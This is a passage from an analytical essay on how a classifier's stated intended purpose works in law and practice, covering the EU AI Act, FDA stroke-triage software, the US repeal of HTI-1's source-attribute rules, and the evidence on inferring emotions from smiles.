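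## The view that the stated purpose should bind in law

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, writes rules on particular uses of AI into law, as Henderson and Lemley prefer. It also gives legal effect to the developer's own statement of purpose. Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that regulators around the world have mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations. The Act, by contrast, is binding, and its method comes from product safety law.

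The maker of a child's car seat states which children the seat is for, such as those weighing up to 18 kilograms. Inspectors then judge the seat by how well it protects children in that range, and nobody faults it for failing to hold an adult. If a shop relabels the seats for heavier children, it has to show that the seats are safe for them, just as the maker would.

This legal model suits classifiers because nobody can test a classifier for every use. A regulator can't judge whether a smile detector works without knowing whether it is meant to sort photos or grade waiters. The legal model also avoids most of the obstacles to enforcing a licence, because the duties come from legislation and don't depend on a contract or copyright.

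### What the AI Act requires

The Act calls the developer a "provider", whether it sells the system or gives it away. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an official online copy of the Act's definitions, includes these two:

- The intended purpose is "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", including the context and conditions of use. It depends on what the provider wrote in the instructions, the sales material and other statements, and the technical documentation.
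- Reasonably foreseeable misuse is a use that doesn't fit the intended purpose but "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems.

Because sales material also counts towards the intended purpose, a provider can't safely state a cautious purpose in the manual and a more ambitious one in the brochure. The Act also defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, so a high score on some other task doesn't count.

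The heavier duties apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Some of these are products, or safety parts of products, that already need an outside safety assessment. The others are stand-alone systems meant for a use listed in the Act's Annex III. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives examples such as sorting CVs, scoring exams, deciding who can get a loan and recognising emotions.

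*Article 13*, as reproduced by RGPD, requires providers of high-risk systems to supply instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". The instructions contain much of what a good model card does, including the intended purpose, the accuracy, the human oversight the system needs and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups of people. They must also describe foreseeable circumstances, including misuse, that could endanger people's health, safety or rights. A model card's author can leave the out-of-scope entry blank, as many do, but a provider who left this information out of the instructions would be breaking the law.

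Deployers have a matching duty under Article 26 to take suitable technical and organisational measures to ensure that they use a high-risk system according to its instructions. Some must also write an assessment of the system's effects on people's rights before they first use it, stating what they will use it for, how often and on whom. *Obligations on deployers*, a table by the law firm Taylor Wessing, lists public bodies and companies that price life and health insurance among these deployers. Most private employers don't have to write one.

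A deployer can also become a provider. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, as amended in July 2026, a company takes on the provider's duties in three cases: it puts its own name on a high-risk system, it substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or it changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

### A mood classifier used on job applicants

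Suppose a software firm sells a classifier that reads customers' emails and labels each writer as pleased, neutral or annoyed, so a shop can answer annoyed customers first. The shop's personnel department then runs cover letters through it and ranks job applicants by how pleased they sound.

At first the classifier isn't high-risk. The Act's definition of an emotion recognition system covers only systems that use biometric data, such as facial images, and the text of an email isn't biometric. So Article 13 doesn't require the software firm to write instructions, and Article 26 doesn't require the shop to follow any that exist. Even if the firm had put "not for job applicants" on a model card, the Act wouldn't require the shop to follow it.

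But ranking job applicants is one of the high-risk uses in Annex III. When the shop starts doing it, it changes the purpose of an ordinary system and makes the system high-risk, so Article 25(1)(c) makes the shop the provider. The shop then needs documentation, a risk management process, human oversight and a formal assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. It would also have to show that the classifier performs well at its new purpose, which is probably impossible because the training data records only whether customers were annoyed and has no information about who makes a good employee.

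The shop can't avoid the high-risk rules by having a recruiter make the final choice. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are meant to help companies and authorities apply these rules. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems* interprets them to mean that human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk, because it doesn't change the system's purpose. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, adds that a recruitment tool may be high-risk if it materially influences the decision. A ranking would normally have that much influence.

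If the classifier instead infers emotions from customers' faces, it is an emotion recognition system and high-risk from the start, so Article 25(1)(c), which covers only systems that weren't high-risk before, doesn't apply. The shop would breach Article 26 by departing from the instructions. It might also become a provider through the rule on substantial modification, whose definition includes changes that result in a new purpose. But the definition begins with "a change to an AI system", and the shop could reply that it changed only the photos it put in. This argument hardly matters if the shop uses the classifier on job applicants, because the Act's ban on emotion recognition at work probably covers hiring too. It would matter if the shop used the classifier to decide who could buy on credit.

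The smile detector from the 2019 paper is probably not an emotion recognition system if people use it as its card describes, because finding smiles in a photo collection doesn't involve inferring what anyone feels. A company that resold it to measure customers' moods would change its purpose and become the provider of a high-risk system. The company couldn't avoid this by calling the output a facial expression, because the draft guidelines, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, also cover systems that use facial expressions, gestures or raised voices as a stand-in for emotions.

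Most of the limits developers write would still not be legally binding. Someone who ignored the line about "younger audiences" and used the smile detector to sort photos of pensioners would have no duties under these articles. A statement of purpose has force under the Act only when the original or the new use is high-risk, and legislators wrote the list of high-risk uses. This is narrower than the view that a stated purpose should bind, though it concentrates the law on uses where a wrong answer can deprive someone of a job or a loan.

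It is also unclear what counts as changing a purpose. The definition relies on the provider's documents, and the shop hasn't written any. A lawyer could argue on a strict reading that private use in a back office doesn't change the system's purpose, but Article 25(1)(c) would then rarely apply to deployers, even though it names them. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on the article. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank report, calls it essential to clarify when these obligations arise and how far they extend.

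### What the first developer still owes

When the shop becomes the provider, the software firm is no longer the provider of that system, but it must still cooperate. It has to give the shop enough technical documentation to assess compliance, tell it about known limitations and ways the system fails, and provide targeted technical access, such as for testing. CERRE worries that such rules may draw companies outside high-risk areas into supporting other companies' compliance.

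The firm can avoid all of this with one sentence, because the duty to help doesn't apply if the first provider has "clearly specified" that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. This exemption makes an out-of-scope statement valuable to the developer in a way that a model card never was, and it gives every developer of an ordinary classifier a reason to paste the same sentence into its documents.

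The exemption is fair to a developer who never wanted its classifier used in recruitment. It could also protect applicants, since a shop that can't get the documentation will struggle to comply and may drop the idea. But a shop that goes ahead will know less about the classifier's faults than it would have with the developer's help.

Anyone who supplies a model or component for a high-risk system must also agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and assistance the supplier will give. People who publish components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model such as a large language model. A research group that released a smile detector under Apache 2.0 would therefore probably not need such an agreement with a company that built it into a high-risk product.

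### When the duties start

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed nearly all of this. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to begin.

| Rules | Original start | Start as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on emotion recognition at work and in education | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
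| High-risk stand-alone systems (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Articles 13, 25 and 26 are all in the postponed part of the Act. In December 2026, a shop that ranks applicants by the tone of their letters doesn't yet have a provider's duties under the Act, though data protection law still applies to it. No one has yet seen how Article 25 works in practice on a high-risk classifier, so the case for it rests on the text and on experience with other products.

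The stated reason for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks Brussels only bought itself more time.

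The amending regulation did not change the definitions of intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, Article 13, Article 26, or the three routes by which a deployer becomes a provider. It rewrote the paragraph on the first provider's duty to help, specifying the documents and access involved, and made breaches of that duty and of the duty to sign a written agreement punishable by fines. For products such as medical devices, it also lets the Commission limit some duties, including those in Articles 13 and 25, where the product's own safety law already gives equal protection.

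If a high-risk system is on the market or in use before the start date for such systems, the Act applies to it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Further copies of the same model may also go on sale without new obligations. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, and the Act's bans apply to older systems too.

This exception fits awkwardly in a law built around purpose, because it depends on changes of design. A shop that began ranking applicants with its mood classifier in November 2027 could apparently continue for years without a provider's duties, as long as nobody altered the software much, while a shop that began two months later would have those duties from the first day.

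### US medical devices

In US law, too, a medical device's intended use depends largely on what the manufacturer claims on the label and in its advertising, and the FDA reviews many devices for that use before they go on sale. A company that sold software for sorting brain scans and then advertised it for diagnosing strokes would generally need new permission from the agency. Doctors, however, may lawfully use a device outside its labelled indication, as BioWorld's *FDA advises on intended use of software* notes. They sometimes have good reason to, for instance when the best device available for a child was tested only on adults.

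The combination causes trouble when doctors depart from the label without realising it. In April 2022 the agency wrote to health care providers about software that looks for large vessel occlusions, blockages in the brain's large arteries that are a common cause of stroke. Fierce Biotech's *FDA says stroke-spotting AI hasn't replaced doctors yet* names Viz.ai and RapidAI among the companies that sell such programs. The software is for triage. It flags suspicious scans so that a specialist can look at them sooner, and the specialist still reads all the others.

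FDA's letter *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022) reported that real-world use suggested providers might not know the software's intended use. The agency warned them that an unflagged scan may still show a blockage, and that some products were not designed or tested to assess every artery in the brain. Using the software for diagnosis could lead to missed or delayed diagnoses, and so to injury or death.

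Suppose the software misses 10 of 100 blockages. In triage, a specialist still reads those ten scans in the normal order and will probably find most of the blockages, though later than is ideal. But if a hurried doctor assumes an unflagged scan is clear, some of those ten patients may go untreated. The false negative rate is 10% in both cases. This is a good argument for judging a classifier against its purpose, because an error rate that is acceptable for sorting a queue can be dangerous for ruling out a stroke.

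The letter is weaker evidence about how often doctors misused the software, because it doesn't count cases or link any injury to a particular product. It also doesn't suggest bad faith. In Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning*, the physician Vivek Bansal suggested that any over-reliance might come from teams trying to do the right thing for a patient under time pressure. The users were trained professionals working with a regulated product that had a legally required label, and the agency still felt it had to remind them of the product's intended use.

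The agency responded mildly, making recommendations, encouraging reports of harm and working with manufacturers on informing their customers. In July 2023 it updated the letter to add a study of how such software performs in practice, but left the recommendations unchanged. Its authority is mainly over device makers, and doctors are free to depart from a device's label.

A European hospital will have less freedom, at least on paper. From August 2028, Article 26 will require it to follow the instructions for its triage software if that software counts as high-risk. The American approach makes sense for doctors, who have years of training, owe a professional duty to the patient and can be sued for malpractice. It would be much harder to defend for a shop's personnel department, which owes applicants no such duty of care and probably knows little about classifiers.

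### Writing the purpose narrowly

If the declared purpose decides which duties apply, a provider has an incentive to declare a harmless one. The software firm could sell its mood classifier to recruiters while excluding recruitment in its terms of service.

Under the draft guidelines, excluding high-risk uses in the terms isn't enough if the provider promotes those uses through its examples, presentation or positioning of the product. A brochure showing a ranked list of applicants would outweigh the exclusion in the terms. The European Commission would also treat a system as high-risk if the provider presents it as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, particularly where those uses are feasible and foreseeable. Hogan Lovells reports that a provider also can't avoid the rules on emotion recognition by renaming the output, for example by calling an angry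 emotion an "angry attitude".

These answers work against a provider whose documents contradict each other, but they do much less about one whose documents are consistent and who knows that a third of its customers are recruiters. The intended purpose depends on what the provider wrote, so the classifier would not count as high-risk for that provider. Each recruiter would instead become a provider, with duties it is less able to carry out because it has neither the training data nor any knowledge of how the classifier was built. The original provider wouldn't have to help, because it clearly excluded high-risk uses.

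Legislators could close the gap by looking beyond the declared purpose, as they did in 2026 for a different technology. The amending regulation added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026, covers systems made for this purpose and also those where such images are "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider hasn't put adequate safeguards in place. A provider therefore can't comply just by declaring another purpose for its image generator.

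A similar rule for classifiers would require the software firm to do something about the recruiters it knows of. The firm could, for example, filter out texts that look like job applications, but a deployer who had downloaded the model could remove the filter. The rule would also be hard to draft, because almost any classifier that sorts people or their writing could help an employer choose between applicants.

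### Arguing over what is foreseeable

Many of these rules depend on what a provider could reasonably foresee, and the Act contains no test for this beyond the word "reasonably". In the case of the mood classifier, a critic would argue that the firm's customers are companies that hire people, and that a personnel department can easily borrow software from another department. The firm would reply that nobody had ever asked it about recruitment and that a cover letter is nothing like a complaint about a late parcel. Both arguments are reasonable, and a provider has to choose between them before it releases the product.

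The provider makes the first assessment, under the supervision of a national authority. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) describes the Commission's practical examples as an aid to case-by-case assessment. A large company can pay lawyers to make that assessment, but a small one may find it cheaper to list every misuse it can think of, which makes a deployer less likely to notice the most important warning.

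Supporters of the Act can fairly reply that courts have decided what was foreseeable in accident cases for generations, and that a fixed list of misuses would soon be out of date. The Act combines the two approaches by listing high-risk uses, and the Commission reviews the list every year and can extend it. But the examples in the guidelines don't settle disputes, because the guidelines are still a draft and won't be binding once adopted. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and its first ruling on a repurposed classifier is probably years away, since the relevant duties don't begin until December 2027.

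## The view that mandatory statements cost more than they help

The EU will require written instructions for stand-alone high-risk systems from December 2027. The United States has had a narrower requirement since January 2025, for hospitals' patient-record software, which ends on 28 December 2026. The agency that created that requirement concluded that the statements cost vendors money and had shown no benefit to patients.

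### What vendors had to write

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs a certification programme for health record software. Vendors can opt out, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes, and nearly all non-federal acute care hospitals use it. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2024), the HTI-1 rule, added duties for predictive tools, which learn relationships from training data and use them to output a prediction, classification or recommendation. A sepsis alert, for example, estimates whether a patient is developing a life-threatening reaction to infection. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls the rule the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records.

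Vendors had to comply from 31 December 2024, according to JD Supra's *Understanding ONC’s Health AI Transparency and Risk Management Regulatory Framework*. They had to give users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supplied with their certified software. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), a summary by a health technology association, lists intended use and out-of-scope use among these attributes. The table shows some of the main subjects, with entries for an invented sepsis alert.

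| Subject | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Output | A score from 0 to 1 for the chance of sepsis within six hours |
| Developer and funding | Built and paid for by the record vendor |
| Intended use and patients | Prompting nurses to check on adults in general wards |
| Out-of-scope use | Children, intensive care patients, and ruling out sepsis |
| Training data | 200,000 stays at four city hospitals |
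| Use of demographic data | Age and sex, but not race |
| Validation and performance | Missed 20% of cases at two hospitals that supplied no training data |
| Maintenance | Yearly check on whether accuracy has changed |

Vendors had to write all this in plain language and put it on the screen, behind a click, or behind a link. Alabama HIMSS's *Healthcare Reform* adds that the software had to let users and other parties fill in the attributes, so a hospital could document a tool it had built or bought elsewhere. Vendors also had to manage the risks of their own tools and publish a summary of how they did it.

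HTI-1 put these duties on vendors and left hospitals free to ignore the out-of-scope entry, so a hospital that used the invented alert on children would not have broken the rule. ONC did try to get people to read the attributes. Its leaflet *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), from the month of the deadline, encouraged clinicians to tell their managers and software developers to "show me the source attributes!"

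### Why the agency changed its mind

Almost a year after the compliance deadline, under a new administration, the same office proposed to drop the requirement. ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025) appeared on 29 December 2025. The office released the final rule, HTI-5, on 26 October 2026. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) sets the main effective date at 60 days after publication, and publication was due on 28 October. The sixtieth day is a Sunday, which probably explains why commentators give the date as Monday 28 December. The old duty applies until then.

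HTI-5 cuts 14 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revises seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). For predictive tools, vendors will no longer have to display source attributes, keep them up to date or manage the tools' risks as a condition of certification (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*).

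According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post critical of the change, ONC justified its final decision by saying that clinicians rarely opened the attributes during care and that the burden of complying discouraged investment. The office also thought that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter that favours the change, adds that ONC had seen no benefits that justified the cost.

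Nobody seems to have published a count of how often clinicians opened the attributes. They may well have done so rarely, since a nurse responding to an alert with six other patients to care for is unlikely to read about training data. The office used the lack of a count to support its proposal, citing "no publicly available evidence" that even one doctor, nurse or administrator had accessed, recorded or changed an attribute. Vendors could presumably have counted the clicks. HTI-1 also required them to report on how customers use certified software, starting with the exchange of records, and ONC could have added source attributes to those reports.

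The evidence on benefits has the same gap. According to Healthcare Dive, ONC said it had no public evidence that the requirement had led anyone to remove a deficient algorithm or test an algorithm on local data. ONC was right that nobody had shown a benefit, but little effort had gone into looking for one. A hospital that turned down a sepsis alert after reading its attributes would have little reason to publish that, and researchers had less than a year to study the question before the proposal came out.

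The costs are better documented, but only for HTI-5 as a whole, which ONC expects to save developers $108.1 million a year. The widely quoted $1.55 billion is the present value of that saving if it continued forever, at a discount rate of 7%. Gayed (2026), in *HHS Just Cut 14 Health IT Mandates. Oracle Health Needs the Runway*, puts the number of affected developers at 466, so the average saving is about $232,000 a year each. All of these figures combine the source attributes with the other changes, such as lighter testing. The vendors' trade group, the EHR Association (2026), welcomed much of HTI-5 in its first statement but did not mention the attributes.

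### The hospitals' side

Critics argue that ONC considered the wrong readers. Nonalgorithmic accepts that "a label that no one reads protects no one", but argues that the main readers were a hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams. Such a team might read the attributes once before the hospital switches the tool on, and again if something goes wrong. Counting clicks at the bedside would miss most of the value of these readings, because one careful reading can decide which alert a whole hospital uses. A large majority of public comments on this part of the proposal opposed the removal.

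One of them came from the California Department of Justice (2026), in a letter signed by the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta. In 2022 Bonta's office had begun asking hospitals how they dealt with racial bias in commercial decision tools. Many replied that they relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was unbiased, and that vendors treated important information as proprietary. These replies are good evidence that hospitals lacked information. But because the inquiry began more than two years before vendors had to comply with HTI-1, it is weak evidence that the 31 attributes gave hospitals what they needed.

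Bonta also cited the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include hospitals and technology companies. About 90% of the more than 150 members who responded to a survey rated AI transparency as important. That is easy to agree with, and the coalition's members probably care about transparency more than most people. The coalition had also introduced its own model cards in 36 health systems. This supports both sides, because those hospitals evidently wanted the cards but got them without relying on the federal requirement.

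The letter's most practical objection concerns discrimination law. Hospitals must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision tools use inputs such as race, sex or age, and HTI-1 made vendors disclose this. After 28 December hospitals will still have that duty, but vendors will no longer have to display the information. This weakens ONC's argument that the discrimination rule can replace HTI-1's requirements, since the 2024 leaflet presented those requirements as a way to help clinicians comply with the discrimination rule. FDA review can't fully replace them either, because many decision tools inside health records fall outside the agency's review of medical devices.

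Some of the letter's examples of biased tools make a better case for disclosure than others. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues showed that a widely used algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were, because it used the cost of past care as a stand-in for medical need and Black patients had less access to care. A statement that the algorithm predicted cost would have given a careful buyer reason to worry. An algorithm at the University of California, San Francisco, predicted which patients would miss appointments so that the clinic could double-book their slots. As a result, the clinic double-booked disadvantaged patients more often. An accurate intended-use statement would not have warned anyone off, because the tool was meant for double-booking.

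Without the federal requirement, a hospital that wants the information can write it into the purchase contract, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. That moves work from one vendor to many buyers. If an alert's attributes took 200 hours to prepare, they would cost $27,800 at $139 an hour, the labour rate that Gayed reports ONC used. Spread across 100 hospitals, that is $278 each, or two hours of labour, and a hospital could spend longer than that negotiating a clause. If even one hospital insists on the information, the vendor has to prepare most of it anyway. The mandate therefore wastes the most money on tools that no buyer would have asked about.

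ONC accepted a very similar argument about security. It had planned to remove all 13 privacy and security criteria, but Gayed reports that it kept them after health care providers objected that they would have to check for the features themselves. Small and rural providers worried most because they have the least power to get those features into a contract. Gayed defends the different treatment by arguing that buyers can't easily verify security. But buyers can't easily verify what data a vendor used to train its sepsis alert either, and a small hospital has no more bargaining power when it asks about that data.

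A cheaper rule might have satisfied both sides. Vendors had to build and maintain screens in the record software where clinicians could see the attributes, although the people most likely to use the attributes were committee members. ONC could have required vendors to give every buyer a document instead. California likewise asked ONC to revise the attributes if providers found them hard to use.

Even good attributes can't replace monitoring a tool in use. Nonalgorithmic describes a Medicare pilot in which AI helps to decide whether patients may have certain treatments. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review raised the figure to 84%, so reviewers approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. No vendor could have put that on a label beforehand. This might suggest that ONC was right to give up on labels and that regulators should focus on monitoring. But HTI-5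 also ends the certification duty to manage a tool's risks after release, so hospitals will have to do more of the monitoring, as well as ask vendors more about their tools.

### A general model has no single intended use

A sepsis alert is built for one task, but a large language model becomes a classifier whenever somebody writes a prompt such as "Does this discharge note suggest that the patient will be back within a month? Answer yes or no." Another customer may use the same model to find toxic comments or sort complaints about parcels. The model's developer didn't choose these categories and may have no labelled examples of them.

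The second argument against mandatory statements is that such a developer can't honestly complete them. It can forbid a use without testing it, as OpenAI does with emotion inference at work. But it would have to test a permitted use to describe it properly, with error rates, and the permitted uses are unlimited. Testing one prompt wouldn't be enough, because a customer who rewords the question may get different answers. One of Tang and colleagues' interviewees made much the same complaint.

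A developer in this position will tend to publish a list of forbidden uses and say little about other uses. A deployer who sees that readmission prediction isn't on the list may easily conclude that the model is good at it, when its absence shows only that the developer didn't forbid it.

HTI-1 dealt with much of this problem by placing the duty on the company that turned a model into a tool. Mondaq's *ONC final rule on health data technology and interoperability* concluded that language models would probably count as predictive tools when vendors of certified software supplied them to support decisions. A vendor that sells a readmission warning built on a language model has chosen the prompt, the patients and the action that follows a "yes", so it can describe and test that use even if the model can do many other things.

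A hospital that writes its own prompt could also write the statement. It knows which patients the model will classify and what staff will do with the answer, and it has old records to test on. It could run the prompt on notes from 200 patients who came back within a month and 200 who didn't. If the model missed 20 of those who came back, its measured false negative rate would be 10%, and given the sample size, the true rate would probably be between 7% and 15%. This is a modest test, but it is more than the model's developer could offer. The results would have fit well in HTI-1's fields for users to fill in, but HTI-5 removes the provisions on source attributes, so vendors will no longer have to provide those fields.

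The test is much harder for rare conditions. If one patient in 100 has the condition, finding 200 such patients means going through about 20,000 records. A large hospital could manage that, but a small clinic probably couldn't. A statement that a deployer writes for itself also gets less scrutiny, because the doctor who is keen on the tool may be the one describing its suitable uses.

The model's developer also knows things that deployers can't see, such as whether the training data contained many medical notes, or when a new version replaced the old one. Jigsaw's unannounced changes to Perspective API caused trouble for this reason. The developer of a general model can reasonably be expected to state which languages it tested, how long an input may be, what weaknesses it knows of and when the model changes, because these facts matter for almost any use. The deployer can then add the intended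 use and the error rates.

The argument from general models is therefore a good reason not to ask one company to write the whole statement. It is a weak reason to end the requirement for a sepsis alert, which has a known purpose and a vendor that tested it. But narrow tools may become less common. Many users of Perspective API, for instance, will probably replace it with a prompt to a general model.

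### The open-source objection

Many open-source developers object to any licence that forbids a field of use, however bad the use. Under the Open Source Initiative's definition, a licence may not, for example, ban business use or genetic research. Open-source software is useful partly because people can build on it without asking permission or explaining their plans. Restrictions also add up, since a company that combines five models, each with its own list of forbidden uses, has to obey all five lists and work out what their authors meant.

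Bans can also block useful research without stopping misuse. A licence that forbids emotion inference could prevent a psychologist from testing whether the smile detector's output is related to happiness, even though the study might supply the best evidence for the ban. A company that uses the detector to grade waiters' moods can probably ignore the licence.

Supporters of restrictive licences can reply that a developer who objects to its detector being used to grade waiters shouldn't have to choose between permitting that use and keeping the model private. A licence can also include an exception for research. These are fair points, but the exception makes the licence longer, adds another term to argue about, and doesn't stop a company that ignores the licence.

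The objection is much weaker against statements that inform users without restricting them. A developer can release a detector under Apache 2.0 and state in its model card that nobody has tested it on children, and anyone can still try it on children. HTI-1 also required vendors to describe out-of-scope uses without forbidding hospitals from using the software in those ways. A person can consistently oppose use restrictions in licences and support mandatory statements.

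The remaining objection is the work these statements require. A volunteer who has to complete 31 fields before sharing a model may decide not to share it. HTI-1 avoided this by placing the duty on vendors of certified software, much as the EU's AI Act spares most suppliers of open-source components. A vendor that built its sepsis alert on a volunteer's model would have had to find out what data the volunteer used. If the volunteer had kept no record, the vendor could have tested the model on its own patients' data or picked a better-documented model.

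## How far the harm of a mismatched use can be foreseen

Model cards, licences and laws that limit a classifier's uses depend on somebody knowing beforehand which uses will go wrong. A developer can't test every use, so it usually argues that the answers will be unreliable when the deployer wants the classifier to do something other than what it learned to do. This argument is very strong for some mismatches, but for others it is a guess until somebody runs a test.

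Errors are also easier to foresee than harm. A smile detector that misreads a face does no damage in a holiday album, but a waiter could lose his job if a restaurant uses the same detector to grade moods.

### A smile is not a feeling

The smile detector's card rules out emotion detection because the labels record how faces looked. This shows only that nobody tested the detector on happiness. If people nearly always smiled when they were happy and hardly ever otherwise, the detector would measure happiness quite well. The prediction of harm therefore depends on when people smile, which psychologists have studied for almost a century.

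Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, reviewed this research for six emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They covered studies of how people move their faces during an emotion and studies of what other people read into those movements. The participants included adults in industrialised countries, people in small remote societies, children, and people blind from birth. Before treating a facial movement as evidence of an emotion, the researchers asked for four things:

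- Reliability: people usually make the movement when they feel the emotion.
- Specificity: people rarely make it when they don't.
- Generalisability: both of these hold across situations and cultures.
- Validity: the person really was in that emotional state.

Reliability and specificity correspond to error rates. A smile detector used to find happy people has a high false negative rate if happy people often don't smile, and a high false positive rate if people often smile for other reasons.

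The evidence on reliability is poor for anyone hoping to read emotions from faces. A summary of 47 studies with 3,599 participants found that people made the expected expression in 19% of emotional episodes on average, and in no more than 25% for any single emotion. Even a detector that never misread a face would therefore miss about three quarters of happy episodes, or more. (The expected expression for happiness is a smile that also raises the cheeks, so a detector that accepted any smile would miss fewer.)

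Researchers know much less about specificity, because most studies did not report how often people made an expression without feeling the emotion. People can deliberately produce the cheek-raising Duchenne smile, which is reputed to show real happiness, and often do so to signal submission or friendliness. In two field studies of judo fighters who had just won, only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 gave a Duchenne smile. Interacting with the audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' reported happiness did. Inferring happiness from smiles would be especially unreliable for a waiter, who smiles at customers all evening as part of the job.

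A developer who wants to build a proper emotion classifier instead would have trouble getting valid labels. No measurement of the body or brain reliably distinguishes one emotion from another, so researchers mostly ask people how they feel. The developer would have to ask the person in every training photo, and some people can't put their feelings into words.

Barrett and colleagues concluded that people smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but that "it is not possible to confidently infer happiness from a smile" (quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*). Companies were selling products that assumed the opposite. Microsoft had advertised that emotions were "cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions", and later withdrew its emotion inference.

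### What other emotion researchers found

In a 2014 survey that Barrett and colleagues cite, however, 119 of the 149 emotion researchers who responded saw compelling evidence that some emotions have universal signals in the face or voice. Even researchers who hold this view accept that people express the same emotion in different ways. Researchers disagree about how much expressions vary, and a deployer needs to know this before relying on them.

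*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) presents some of the best evidence for the link between facial reactions and feelings. It reports on people in North America, Europe and Japan who reacted to 2,185 evocative videos. The researchers could use the facial reactions to a video to predict the average feelings it produced with "remarkable accuracy". But individuals varied a great deal, partly because they felt different things about the same video.

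A film studio that shows a trailer to 500 people might learn something from how many of them smile, because individual quirks partly cancel out. A restaurant manager who wants to know whether one waiter is miserable can't rely on that averaging. The card's exclusion of emotion detection is therefore better supported for judging one person than for measuring a crowd, though it covers both.

Happiness may also be one of the easier emotions to read. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021) analysed photos of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotions, the actors showed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate reliability and specificity. The smile detector therefore has a slightly better chance of being right than an anger detector would. But this finding may not apply at work, because actors want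 an audience to recognise the emotion and most people at work don't.

Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn’t Making It*, object to the field's reliance on posed faces. They argue that researchers have confused what people's faces do when they feel something with how observers respond to a face. A developer makes the same mistake by treating a classifier's agreement with annotators as evidence of what the people in the photos felt.

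### The EU's ban on emotion inference

The EU's AI Act prohibits selling or using AI systems to infer people's emotions at work or in education from their faces, voices or other biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer in the EU who used the smile detector to grade waiters' moods would violate the Act, even if the detector's model card listed this as an intended use.

The Act's preamble gives two reasons for concern. The first is scientific, and covers limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability, the same three shortcomings that Barrett and colleagues give. The second is the imbalance of power between employers and workers, and between schools and pupils. A waiter who dislikes an emotion-reading camera at work can't change employers as easily as a shopper can change shops.

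The exceptions make little sense if doubts about the science are the only reason for the ban, because a classifier that mistakes concentration for anger in an office will make the same mistake in a clinic. They are easier to defend as a judgment about harm, since a doctor may use a weak signal alongside many others to help a patient, while an employer may use it to dismiss someone. The Act doesn't count pain or tiredness as emotions, so a camera that detects a lorry driver nodding off needs no exception.

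Legislators adopted the ban without waiting for a count of workers who had lost their jobs because of a mood score. That seems reasonable here, because they could easily see who would suffer from the errors and had decades of research on the mismatch, which is more evidence than exists for most mismatches.

### Faces unlike the training data

The smile detector can also misjudge smiles when it is used on a different mix of people. Its false discovery rate was much higher for older men than for other groups, and its false negative rate was higher for men as a whole. Because of these results, Mitchell and colleagues had doubts about using it with a diverse audience, and they suggested further training on photos of older men.

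The card's error rates go no higher than 14%, so "much higher" probably means something near that. The detector may be no worse at judging whether older men are smiling. Suppose it makes 10% errors of both kinds, and 40 out of 100 older men in the photos are smiling. It correctly labels 36 of them as smiling and wrongly labels six of the other 60 the same way, so six of its 42 "smiling" answers, or 14%, are wrong. If 50 of the men were smiling, the figure would be 10%. Older men would then have a higher false discovery rate because they smiled less in the photos, and extra training photos might not help much. Mitchell and colleagues don't discuss this possibility, but the card also charts false positive rates by group, which would help a reader check it.

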